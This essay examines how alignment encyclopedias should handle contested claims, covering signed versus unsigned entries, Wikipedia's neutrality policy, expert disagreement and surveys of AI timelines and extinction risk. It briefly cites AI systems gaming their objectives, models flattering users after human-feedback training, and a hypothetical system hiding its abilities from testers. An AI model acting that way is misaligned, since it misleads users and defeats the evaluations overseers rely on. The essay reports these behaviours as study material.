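# Signed entries or a consensus voice: how reference works should present contested claims in AI alignment

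## What signed entries and consensus-voice entries are

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people intend, and the research field that works on it. Encyclopedias, wikis, handbooks and other reference works on alignment use two main formats for their articles. A signed entry names the person or people responsible for it. A consensus-voice entry represents the reference work as a whole, and no individual author is responsible for it. Academic encyclopedias mostly use signed entries, while Wikipedia uses the consensus voice.

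Alignment is an awkward subject for either format because it has few settled results. An editor can print some things without worry, such as the many documented cases of AI systems exploiting loopholes in the goals they were given. One system, which earned points for hitting targets in a simulated boat race, learned to go in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly. But readers also want to know whether more capable systems will seek power, whether they will resist correction, and how hard it would be to prevent this. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural network research, have warned that misaligned AI could endanger human civilization. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them, is sceptical.

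There is also no standard text to copy from. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) tried to answer critics who think their work at the AI company Mechanize will destroy the world, and complained that there was "no standard argument to respond to". They are a party to the dispute, but Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), whom they treat as the central figure on the other side, had made a similar complaint in *AI alignment*, a page on the wiki Arbital. He warned newcomers that the field had no good introductory article or survey paper. Surveys have appeared since, but the arguments about risk continue, and an editor who left them out would omit much of what readers come for.

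### Three separate choices

An editor choosing between signed entries and a consensus voice has three separate decisions to make. The first is whether the entry carries a signature. The second is whether it defends a position (an arguing entry) or reports the positions people hold without taking one (a surveying entry). The third is whether its sentences use in-text attribution, which means naming in the sentence who holds a claim ("X argues that...").

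Corrigibility is the property of an AI system that lets its developers correct it when they find they have given it the wrong values. When the discussion site LessWrong took over Arbital's pages, its team published a list of recommended reading in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. The list's description of the corrigibility page ends with the words "An unnatural property to build into an agent." An editor could state this disputed claim as fact, or write that Yudkowsky considers corrigibility an unnatural property to build into an agent. The second version stays true even if Yudkowsky is wrong. Either version can appear in a signed or unsigned article, and either can open a defence of the claim or a survey of the replies to it.

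Publications combine the choices differently. For instance, under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Guidelines and Policies for Entry Content*, named philosophers write neutral surveys and usually name the holder of an idea in parentheses after it.

| Publication | Signature | Argues or surveys | How the text treats disputed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Unsigned | Surveys | Names who holds an opinion |
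| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | Signed | Surveys | Cites the holder, usually in parentheses |
| Many Arbital pages | One author's voice, often with a byline | Argues | Often asserts them directly |
| Unsigned newspaper editorials | Unsigned | Argues | Often asserts them directly |

Removing the author's name from a text does not make it neutral, since newspaper editorials are usually unsigned and still argue for a position. An institute that publishes an unsigned explainer on AI risk may also be writing an editorial, even if the page doesn't look like one.

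Arguing and surveying also overlap. Yudkowsky begins the Arbital page on alignment much as any encyclopedist would, with a definition and a warning that "advanced agent" and "good" stand for ideas still under debate. He then argues for one side while discussing the vocabulary. He says "control problem" sounds adversarial, as if the rocket were already pointing the wrong way. He also says "AI safety" understates how far alignment belongs to the ordinary work of building an advanced system, since engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for making bridges that stay up. A reader who wanted only to learn what the words mean also gets a thesis about how people should build AI, though the byline at least shows whose thesis it is.

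People who agree about whether entries should be signed can still disagree about whether to attribute a claim in the text. In November 2025 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, objected to the site's article "Gaza genocide", which opened by describing the genocide as a fact in Wikipedia's own voice. Wilmot (2026) reports in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* that Wales suggested saying instead that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected the characterization" of Israel's actions as genocide. Other volunteers, who had spent a long time weighing the evidence, were angry, and one told Wales to "Show your homework". Attributing a claim makes it look more doubtful, which misleads readers when the sources strongly support it. An alignment editor will face the same problem with every finding that most researchers accept and a few reject.

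Wikipedia's lack of signatures follows from the way its volunteers work. As Rhododendrites (2025) points out in *With Grokipedia, top-down control of knowledge is new again*, they are "editors" and not "authors". They may not add original ideas or analysis, so their disputes shift from what is true to which sources to use and how. This also changes who is responsible for the text. Under an early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, anyone who saved a change took responsibility for the entire article, and dividing the sentences into mine and yours was out of place. A reader who spots a mistake can correct it or raise it on the article's discussion page, but no particular person owes that reader an answer.

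### Neutral point of view, due weight and false balance

Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule requires articles to fairly represent the significant views found in reliable sources. Under this rule, an article on AI risk would report that some researchers expect advanced systems to seek power and others doubt it, give each side's reasons, and leave the question open.

Wales gave the original advice in early 2001, writing in *NeutralPointOfView* that the easiest way to make writing more encyclopedic is to describe what people believe "rather than what is so". The fuller version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy turns this into a procedure. It defines a fact as a piece of information that nobody seriously disputes, and an opinion as one that somebody does. Editors may assert facts, and they may include an opinion if they attribute it to someone, which makes the statement a fact.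 For example, "God exists" is an opinion, but "Thomas Aquinas believed that God exists" is a fact. Editors should then include the competing opinions in the same way.

The definition classes a statement as fact or opinion by whether people seriously dispute it, regardless of whether it is true. A false statement that everyone believes therefore counts as a fact, an odd consequence that the policy's writers openly accepted. If the editors have followed the rule, a sentence in the consensus voice shows only that they found no serious dispute, though readers may well take it to mean more. In alignment, the boat race can go into the consensus voice, but the claim about corrigibility needs a name attached.

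Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), most of them staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, warn in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* that the rule is often misread as requiring balance. It requires an impartial summary, and an impartial summary of a lopsided literature will be lopsided. Editors also break the rule when they present a fact as somebody's opinion, as in "Scientists believe that the Earth is round." An alignment entry that opened with "Some researchers claim that AI systems exploit loopholes" would make that mistake.

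Due weight means giving each view space in proportion to its standing in the reliable sources. If most of the published work on power-seeking treats it as a real risk and a smaller part doubts it, an entry gives the doubters some space, but less. Johnson and colleagues consider due weight as important as impartial wording and often much harder to assess. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. Under the early version of the policy, editors went by how widely experts on the subject, or the concerned parties, held a view, whereas today they go by its prominence in reliable sources. The two measures probably agree most of the time in an old discipline, but they may not in alignment, because people in the field do much of their arguing on forums such as LessWrong, which an editor may or may not accept as a reliable source.

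False balance means presenting two views as equally supported when they are not. An entry would do this if it gave one paragraph to the many documented cases of AI systems gaming their objectives and another of the same length to a lone critic who denies that it ever happens. Careless attribution has the same effect. The sentence "A says that systems game their objectives, but B disagrees" makes a disagreement between a large literature and one dissenter look like a disagreement between two people.

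Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, rejects the idea of false balance. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he argues that using the term means picking winners and losers. People with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so a rule that begins by choosing the reliable sources favors one side before anyone starts writing. Sanger wants Wikipedia to return to its original policy, under which an article was never to "state, imply, or insinuate" that one side is correct.

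Sanger has a point about sources, and it matters especially in a young field where part of the dispute is over who counts as an expert. The history is less helpful to Sanger's case, because Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy called for proportion long before Sanger's present complaint about it. The early text that contains those same words also includes a rule against giving a small minority's view as much attention as a very popular one, and it dismisses as "bogus" a kind of fairness that would treat pseudoscience as equal to science.

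The essay's more useful point for an editor is that a text is neutral only relative to some range of views. In Sanger's example, an encyclopedia of American politics can take a right to own firearms for granted and discuss the restrictions on it evenly, but the same wording would look biased in an encyclopedia of British politics. Alignment reference works have this problem even in their titles. A survey of methods for keeping advanced AI under control might be fair to every researcher working on those methods, and a sceptic would still object that it assumes the danger is real. No wording avoids this objection, but the editor can state at the outset which disagreements the work covers and what it takes for granted. Sanger would go further and let Wikipedia carry competing articles on one subject, each neutral within a declared framework.

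Arbital's builders also objected to the policy, but they thought Wikipedia reached too few verdicts, whereas Sanger thinks it reaches too many. They wrote in Arbital's *learning from Wikipedia* that checking claims against reliable sources works well enough for the population of a country but does not help with "controversial, unsettled topics", where a reader comes away with plenty of information and no answer. A surveying entry can feel like that to someone who has a decision to make. Whether an arguing entry serves such a reader better depends on whether its author is right, which is hard for the reader to judge on an unsettled topic.

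### From the Encyclopédie to Wikipedia

The French *Encyclopédie* (1751–1772) was the first encyclopedia with signed contributions from numerous collaborators. Denis Diderot edited it, with Jean le Rond d'Alembert for roughly the first decade. At least 139 people wrote for it, and they did not share a social class or an ideology. The first *Encyclopædia Britannica* (1768–1771) was presented as a collective work, credited on its title page to "a Society of Gentlemen in Scotland", but one man, William Smellie, had compiled almost all of the articles. Britannica later recruited eminent scholars, including some of the best known of their time for its eleventh edition (1910–1911). The *Dictionary of National Biography*, a British work of the late nineteenth century, had some 700 contributors, who signed their entries with names or initials.

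Wales and Sanger began on the academic model with Nupedia, a free online encyclopedia they opened in March 2000. Volunteers with expert knowledge wrote the articles, and editors, most of whom were supposed to hold PhDs, took each one through seven steps of review. Nupedia published 21 articles in its first year. In January 2001 the two started Wikipedia as a side project where anyone could draft material before it went to the reviewers. Wikipedia had 200 articles after a month and 18,000 after a year, while Nupedia closed in 2003 with about two dozen. A philosopher had first drafted Wikipedia's neutrality policy for Nupedia, so the rule against taking sides was originally meant for experts under review. Wikipedia kept the rule when it dropped the requirement of expertise. The English edition now has more than seven million articles, and since October 2025 it has had a machine-written rival,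 Grokipedia, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Sanger left in 2002 and spent years campaigning against what Wikipedia's neutrality had become. In 2026, according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), the site banned Sanger after he tried to recruit outside followers to help change its rules on how articles represent different viewpoints. The rules allowed him to propose the change, but not to pursue it that way.

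## What a reader can learn from a consensus statement and from a signed argument

Suppose a reference work prints the sentence "Most alignment researchers expect very capable AI systems to seek power." A reader who trusts the work learns what most researchers expect, but not why they expect it. If the work instead prints an essay by a named researcher who argues for the same conclusion, the reader learns that researcher's reasons and can look up their employer, qualifications and past predictions. But the reader still doesn't know how many other researchers agree.

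### The novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice should choose between two self-described experts who contradict each other. Scientists can judge one another by starting from their own views of the subject, but a novice has no such views, or none firm enough to rely on. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot check it and exoteric if the novice can. Technical arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, and the novice also has trouble judging whether the premises support the conclusion.

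Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might still use. The two formats supply different parts of the list.

| Kind of evidence | What a consensus statement supplies | What a signed argument supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Little or nothing | One side in full, the other as its opponent describes it |
| Agreement from other experts | A count or a summary | Nothing, unless the author reports it |
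| Appraisals of the experts, including credentials | Only the reputation of the reference work | The author's training and posts, and the editor's choice of author |
| Interests and biases | Nothing about individuals | A name, from which readers can find employers and funders |
| Track records | Only the record of the reference work | The author's past claims |

Arguments can help a novice in two ways. A reader may come to accept the premises and see that they support the conclusion, which Goldman calls direct justification. Otherwise, the reader can get indirect evidence from how the dispute goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the reader has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing much. A single signed entry offers almost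 none of this indirect evidence because the opponent isn't there to reply. To provide it, an editor would need to print the opponent's reply and the author's answer to it.

Information about interests is often easier for a novice to get. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In alignment, a reader who knows that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu work at an AI company can allow for that when reading their essay against predictions of doom, and can also allow for the interests of an author whose nonprofit raises money by warning about AI.

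Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can sometimes check one because a statement that only experts can judge at one time may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000, hardly anyone could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone outside there will know. A person who keeps getting such questions right probably knows something, especially if each question had thousands of possible answers.

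Signatures let readers judge authors by their record on some alignment claims. A prediction about what AI systems will do within two years can soon be checked, and a signature shows who made it. The claims readers care about most are harder to check. We may not learn whether systems far more capable than people would resist correction until it is too late to use the answer. A good record on short-term forecasts is some evidence of an author's judgment on that question, though probably not much, because the two require different knowledge.

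### When agreement counts as evidence

A consensus statement is stronger evidence when the experts behind it reached their views separately. Suppose nine judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least five are right is the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k), or about 90%, where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of nine. If eight of the judges copy the ninth, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

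Partial copying also makes the majority less reliable. If three independent leaders each have two followers, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If one leader has four followers, those five form a majority, and the figure drops back to 70% however carefully the other four judges think.

A split vote is even harder to interpret. Suppose six judges answer yes, three answer no, and the reader began with no leaning either way. Each independent judge's answer multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. If all nine are independent, the odds for yes are (7/3)³, and yes has about a 93% chance of being right. But if the six are one leader and five copyists, they count as one judge against three. The odds are then (7/3)² in favor of no, and the minority has about an 84% chance of being right. In both cases, an encyclopedia could truthfully report that two thirds of the experts say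 yes.

Goldman gives the general condition. Let X and Y be two experts and H a hypothesis that both believe. Once the novice has taken X's belief into account, Y's belief adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A blind follower fails this test because they agree with X with probability 1, whether X is right or wrong. Someone who follows X 80% or 40% of the time also fails if that rate is the same in both cases. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y can pass by working from separate evidence, such as another experiment. Y can also pass by listening to X's reasons, looking for objections X never considered, and agreeing only after answering them.

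In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects Goldman's principle about non-independence. He thinks it is false in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail when a novice doesn't know how reliable a leading expert is. People choose whom to follow, and if they choose with any skill, a large following is some evidence that the expert is reliable. In a field with a few famous writers, this should raise a reader's confidence a little, but less than the same number of independent opinions would.

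Alignment researchers' opinions are probably less independent of one another than opinions in most fields. Goldman considers it extremely common for two people in the same intellectual domain to have learned, directly or indirectly, from the same third person. Alignment is also young and small, and many of its people have read the same few writers, including Yudkowsky, and argue on the same forums. People tend to enter the field because the arguments for risk convinced them, so a poll of its members partly reflects who chose to join. Sceptics who share a training in machine learning may have a similar problem.

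Researchers who have all read the same argument can still test it for themselves. Someone who reads Yudkowsky's case that corrigibility is unnatural, tries hard to build a counterexample and fails has added evidence, unlike someone who only repeats the conclusion. Agreement among ten researchers who rely on three unrelated experiments also deserves more weight than agreement among thirty who rely on one essay. A percentage doesn't show these differences, so an editor who prints one should also describe the separate experiments or arguments behind the agreement.

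### Trusting a text that nobody signed

Philosophers have debated the consensus voice mainly by discussing Wikipedia. In *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, Don Fallis (2008) defended the site by its consequences, asking whether people know more because it exists. He argued that Wikipedia should be compared with whatever people would otherwise have read, which is often a free website near the top of their search results. Besides reliability, he considered how much people can learn from a source, how fast they can learn it and how many people can reach it. Wikipedia does well on those measures even if a traditional encyclopedia contains fewer errors.

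Fallis argued that people trust an encyclopedia entry because they trust the process that produced it. Hardly anyone has time to research an author's qualifications and biases. According to Fallis, general encyclopedias rarely say who wrote each entry, and Wikipedia's readers can at least inspect the editing history and the editors' discussions. Anonymity also lets people publish criticism of someone who might retaliate. This protection could matter in alignment, where some of the best-informed critics of AI companies work for them.

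In 2009 the journal *Episteme* published an issue on Wikipedia. As Ross (2009) reported in *Philosophers analyze Wikipedia*, Fallis introduced it and Sanger wrote one of its four articles. In another, P. D. Magnus (2009), in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, described five ways in which people check claims they find online, and argued that Wikipedia frustrates all of them to some extent:

- **Authority:** readers ask whether the source is reliable. Wikipedia varies so much from one article to the next that its name settles little. Magnus compares "claims made in Wikipedia" to claims made in New York, as opposed to claims made in the *New York Times*.
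- **Plausible style:** readers ask whether a supposed physicist writes like one. On Wikipedia, editors who know nothing about physics may have tidied the prose.
- **Plausible content:** readers reject a claim that is absurd on its face, whoever makes it. On Wikipedia other editors have usually deleted the absurd claims already, so this check catches few of the errors that remain.
- **Calibration:** readers check the parts they know about and extend their trust to the rest. Many other people could have checked and corrected those same parts, so their accuracy is weak evidence about the remainder.
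- **Sampling:** readers compare several sources, but many websites copy from Wikipedia. In Goldman's terms they are non-discriminating reflectors.

Magnus gives a numerical example of the problem with plausible content. If nine in ten of the claims people add to an encyclopedia are false, and editors keep every true claim and remove 95% of the false ones, then ten true claims and four or five false ones remain from every hundred added. Nearly a third of the finished text is false, though all of it looks plausible.

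Fallis had already answered an earlier version of this argument. Spelling and grammar mistakes don't correlate with inaccuracy, so readers lose little when editors fix them, and deleting an absurd claim protects anyone who would have believed it. Magnus replied that this might show that Wikipedia does more good than harm, but readers still need to know which sentences to believe. I think both are right, and Magnus's reply should make editors wary of polishing prose, because a consensus-voice article on alignment can make a crank's paragraph read as smoothly as a specialist's.

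Deborah Tollefsen argued in 2007 that a group can sometimes testify as a group, not just through its members, and that ordinary accounts of when to believe a person can extend to groups. Tollefsen's *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony* examines whether Wikipedia is such a source. If a reference work testifies as a group, readers can judge it by its record, as they would a person. Judging by record suits a small alignment encyclopedia with one editorial process better than it suits Wikipedia, where Magnus found that the communities behind two philosophy articles could differ completely.

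K. Brad Wray, in *The Epistemic Cultures of Science and Wikipedia*, objected that scientists who publish something false may damage their reputations, whereas Wikipedia's contributors "stand to lose nothing". Joseph Reagle, in a reply quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Defending Wikipedia's methodology*, complained that Wray never mentions Wikipedia's rules on neutral point of view, original research and verifiability. The reply partly answers the objection, because when an article cites a researcher for a claim, that researcher has a reputation at stake even if the editor does not. In-text attribution therefore gives readers much of what a signature does, including credentials, interests and a track record, but they still learn nothing about the person who decided which researchers to cite or leave out.

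### What readers do with a consensus

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, ran an experiment with 10,527 people. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Others also read that 88% agree that climate change is a crisis, and a control group read neither message. The 97% message corrected people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average reader above 68% of the control group. Their own beliefs about climate change rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average reader above 52% to 54% of the control group. The message had no direct effect on support for public action, and adding the crisis figure brought no further gains.

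The participants were online convenience samples, and about two thirds had university degrees, so the exact effect sizes may not hold for the general public. But the pattern matches the earlier meta-analyses that Većkalov and colleagues cite, which found an effect of 0.56 on perceived consensus and about 0.1 on personal attitudes. The messages also worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less and on people with right-leaning views, which is evidence against the fear that a consensus message only hardens opposition.

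Some researchers expect the small changes to add up. In the "gateway belief" model, correcting people's view of the consensus slightly increases their belief and worry, which together predict support for action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pooled the evidence and concluded that highlighting the consensus increases support. Though these effects may disappoint a campaigner, they are fairly reassuring for an encyclopedia, because readers mainly learned how far scientists agree, which is what the message stated.

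Understating a consensus can also affect readers. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to five groups. Four groups read that scientific agreement on either climate change or genetically modified food was high or low, and the fifth was a control. The high and low figures for climate change were 97% and 63%. The paper reports that changes in perceived consensus shifted people's beliefs. False balance may have a similar effect, because an article that gives one supporter and one critic equal space may leave readers with a low estimate of agreement. However, participants read a figure, not a two-sided article. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a low estimate changes beliefs, but it doesn't measure how far false balance lowers the estimate.

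It may help to tell readers what a consensus is. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues explained the term "scientific consensus" before telling people what most scientists think. According to Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change*, this worked for the safety of genetically modified food and less well for the human causes of climate change. An alignment editor has more to explain, including who counts as a researcher and how they were counted. Readers have heard much less about alignment than about climate change, so a consensus figure could sway them more, even if it is unreliable.

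It is less clear whether a byline changes readers' trust. Magnus thinks it rarely does in a newspaper, because readers rely on the paper and not on the reporter, and Fallis makes a similar point about encyclopedias. Both argue from ordinary practice, and neither tested the claim on readers. Their argument is also weaker for a new publication. Readers can rely on the reputation of the *New York Times* without knowing the reporter, but a new alignment encyclopedia has no reputation, so a known author may be the only reason a stranger has to believe it. Separate experiments have examined how signing affects the author.

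### Can a layperson use the reasons?

The best argument for a consensus statement is that most readers cannot judge a signed argument. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for novices to settle a technical dispute themselves, since the experts' training gives them a large advantage. The paper also expresses doubt about Goldman's method of judging the experts. To judge a signed entry arguing that corrigibility is unnatural, a reader must assess claims about how an agent with fixed goals would treat an attempt to change them. A layperson who finds the entry convincing may have learned mainly that the author writes well, and an equally good essay on the other side might have convinced them of the opposite.

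That argument seems right for claims that nearly all experts accept after investigating separately. A reader who hears that 97% agree can stop there and will usually be correct. The argument is weaker when experts split sixty to forty and have read the same books. The reader then learns little from the split about which side is right, and most of what they can learn is in the experts' reasons.

A survey figure alone can also mislead by combining people who give the same answer for conflicting reasons. One researcher may reject the claim that AI will take power because they doubt that AI systems will seek it. Another may expect systems to seek it but trust the safeguards to hold. Both count as "no", but a reader deciding whether to pay for safeguards needs to know the difference.

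Consensus figures also go out of date, and in AI this happens quickly. Suppose most researchers doubt that a system would hide its abilities from testers, because no one has seen one do it. Readers who know that reason, and not just the percentage of researchers who agree, can change their minds as soon as someone reports a convincing case, instead of waiting for the next survey.

Readers also differ in expertise. A machine learning engineer can check premises that a legislator cannot, though the legislator may have a technical adviser who can. Giving reasons helps these readers and does little harm to the others, provided the entry also reports how many experts accept those reasons. The worst format for a novice is a persuasive signed essay that doesn't say how widely other experts share its author's view.

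## Finding out how contested a claim is

For most claims in alignment, nobody has counted how many experts accept them. An editor who wants to tell readers has to decide what kind of claim it is, measure the disagreement, and decide whose opinions to count. This section follows five claims through those steps: that models trained on human feedback can flatter users, that human-level AI will arrive by a certain date, that AI has some chance of causing human extinction, that "alignment" has a particular meaning, and that AI companies should pause development.

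### What kind of claim is it?

| Kind of claim | Example | Where an editor should look |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental finding | Models trained on human feedback can flatter users | Experiments, replications and failed replications |
| Forecast | The date of human-level AI | Surveys, with their exact wording and spread of answers |
| Definition | What "alignment" means | How different authors use the word |
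| Conceptual argument | A capable system will do what we ask for and not what we want | Published objections and the replies to them |
| Value judgement | AI companies should pause development | Polls, and the reasons people give on each side |

Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters like agreement, the training rewards agreement, and the chatbot may end up praising a bad poem or dropping a correct answer when the user objects. The claim in the table is only that models *can* do this, so good experiments on a few models are enough to establish it, and a poll of researchers would add almost nothing. The editor should check whether separate teams got the same result or tried and failed to.

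Small changes in wording can make a claim much harder to support. "Training on human feedback makes models flatter users" requires a comparison with similar models trained another way, while "Models usually flatter users" requires a representative sample of conversations.

Writers use "alignment" in different senses, and no experiment can show which is right. Some mean getting a system to do what its developers intend, and others mean giving it good values, which the developers may not have. An editor can collect these senses, say which one the reference work follows, and then check whether a dispute that looks factual comes from people using the word differently. For example, two researchers may disagree about whether alignment is going well but agree about every experiment, because one is thinking of today's chatbots and the other of systems too capable for people to supervise.

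The choice of definition also changes survey results. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most and sorted the written answers into categories. They put 4% of the answers under "alignment and control" and 3% under existential risk, a separate category. A writer who uses "alignment" to mean preventing human extinction would have sorted the answers differently.

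Some claims belong to more than one kind. An estimate of the chance of extinction is a forecast, but there are no past cases to calculate it from, so it depends on conceptual arguments. The claim that AI development should pause is partly a value judgement and partly a forecast about what a pause would achieve. An editor should split such claims into parts before measuring how contested each part is.

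### The date of human-level AI

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey and appeared in a journal two years later. The survey team contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, the group also ran the survey in 2024 but had not yet published the results.

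Grace and colleagues asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. They asked other participants a similar-sounding question, when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, and the forecast gave that a 50% chance by 2116. The form of the question also affected the answers. People who named a year for a given probability put the 50% chance 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

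Each participant gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, so that year is not the answer of a typical participant either. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

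The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, along with superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The report gives no response rate, though 264 experts and superforecasters answered both this wave and the one from the previous summer. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work, for at most five times the cost of their labor. It asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it happens, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

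Experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming that it arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives overall chances of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065, so the even chance falls somewhere between those years. The calculation is approximate because medians from separate questions don't multiply exactly. An encyclopedia could easily drop the assumption and write "experts expect AGI by 2050", and the institute's own heading comes close to this.

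The panelists were also predicting how the panel would vote, and answers to such questions are easy to misreport. In an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panelists would describe progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, and it presented the answers as the chance of each scenario. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and would answer 20% for a scenario they give no chance. Readers objected, and the institute revised its wording (see the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*).

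The same wave shows how quickly such figures go out of date. The institute asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. By November, an academic AI researcher wrote in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that it had become very hard to find a concrete task that colleagues would say AI surely couldn't do soon. An entry that uses the AI Impacts date should therefore say "in October 2023" in the same sentence.

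### The chance of human extinction

AI Impacts also asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because some people gave very high figures. A second version of the question covered the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI. This narrower event can't be more likely, yet the median among people who got this version was at least 10%. Participants evidently don't have precise probabilities in mind, so an entry shouldn't treat 5% and 10% as different findings.

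The median also doesn't show how many participants were seriously concerned. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (September 2026) made one person's estimate a headline. The comparison isn't exact, because killing everyone is worse than permanent loss of power, but the number would not have stood out in the survey.

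A survey with a 15% response rate is informative about the other 85% only if the people who answered resemble the people who didn't. On the first version, 47% of those who answered gave at least 10%. If everyone who didn't answer would have given less, the true share is 0.15 × 0.47, or about 7%. If they would all have given at least 10%, it is about 92%.

AI Impacts offers some good evidence that its survey respondents represent the field. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Participants who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that the figure came from worried people volunteering in large numbers. It doesn't show that the figure is a good forecast, and Grace and colleagues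 call their participants experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues appears to contradict all this. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the responses they analysed come to about 4% of the invitations. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, behind malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets, and they criticise AI Impacts for demanding probabilities, which they say conceal how unsure researchers are.

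The two results are compatible, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Printing only the 3% makes researchers look untroubled, while printing only the 5% makes extinction look like their main concern. An editor can avoid both impressions by printing the two figures with the questions that produced them, which takes two sentences.

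Some participants reject the question. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". This is a fair complaint about using the number as a risk assessment. The editor can follow it up by looking for the mechanisms people have proposed and what critics say about them.

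AI Impacts did test one such argument. It summarised a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a very capable system may carry out a request to the letter even when the people who made it wanted something else. Of those who answered, 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field, though most did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. These answers establish that researchers take the argument seriously, but they don't show which step the doubters reject. An entry on Russell's argument, or on the dispute over corrigibility, also has to include that.

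### One cluster or two camps

Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance that each of two claims is true:

| | Estimates (%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 35, 40, 45, 45, 50, 50, 55, 55, 60, 65 | 50 | 50 |
| Claim B | 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 90, 95, 95, 97, 98 | 50 | 50 |

"Researchers put the chance at about 50%" is a good summary of claim A, but no researcher holds that view of claim B. Half of them think claim B is almost certainly false and half think it is almost certainly true, so the same summary would mislead readers into believing that researchers are unsure. The median for claim B also depends heavily on who responds. It falls to 10% if the researcher who said 98% misses the survey, and rises to 90% if the one who said 2% misses it instead. Removing the highest or lowest answer for claim A leaves its median at 50%.

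The two cases differ in the range covered by the middle half of the answers, which is 45% to 55% for claim A and 5% to 95% for claim B. An editor should ask for that range, or preferably a chart of all the answers, before writing a summary sentence. If there are two camps, the entry needs a sentence on each and another on what divides them.

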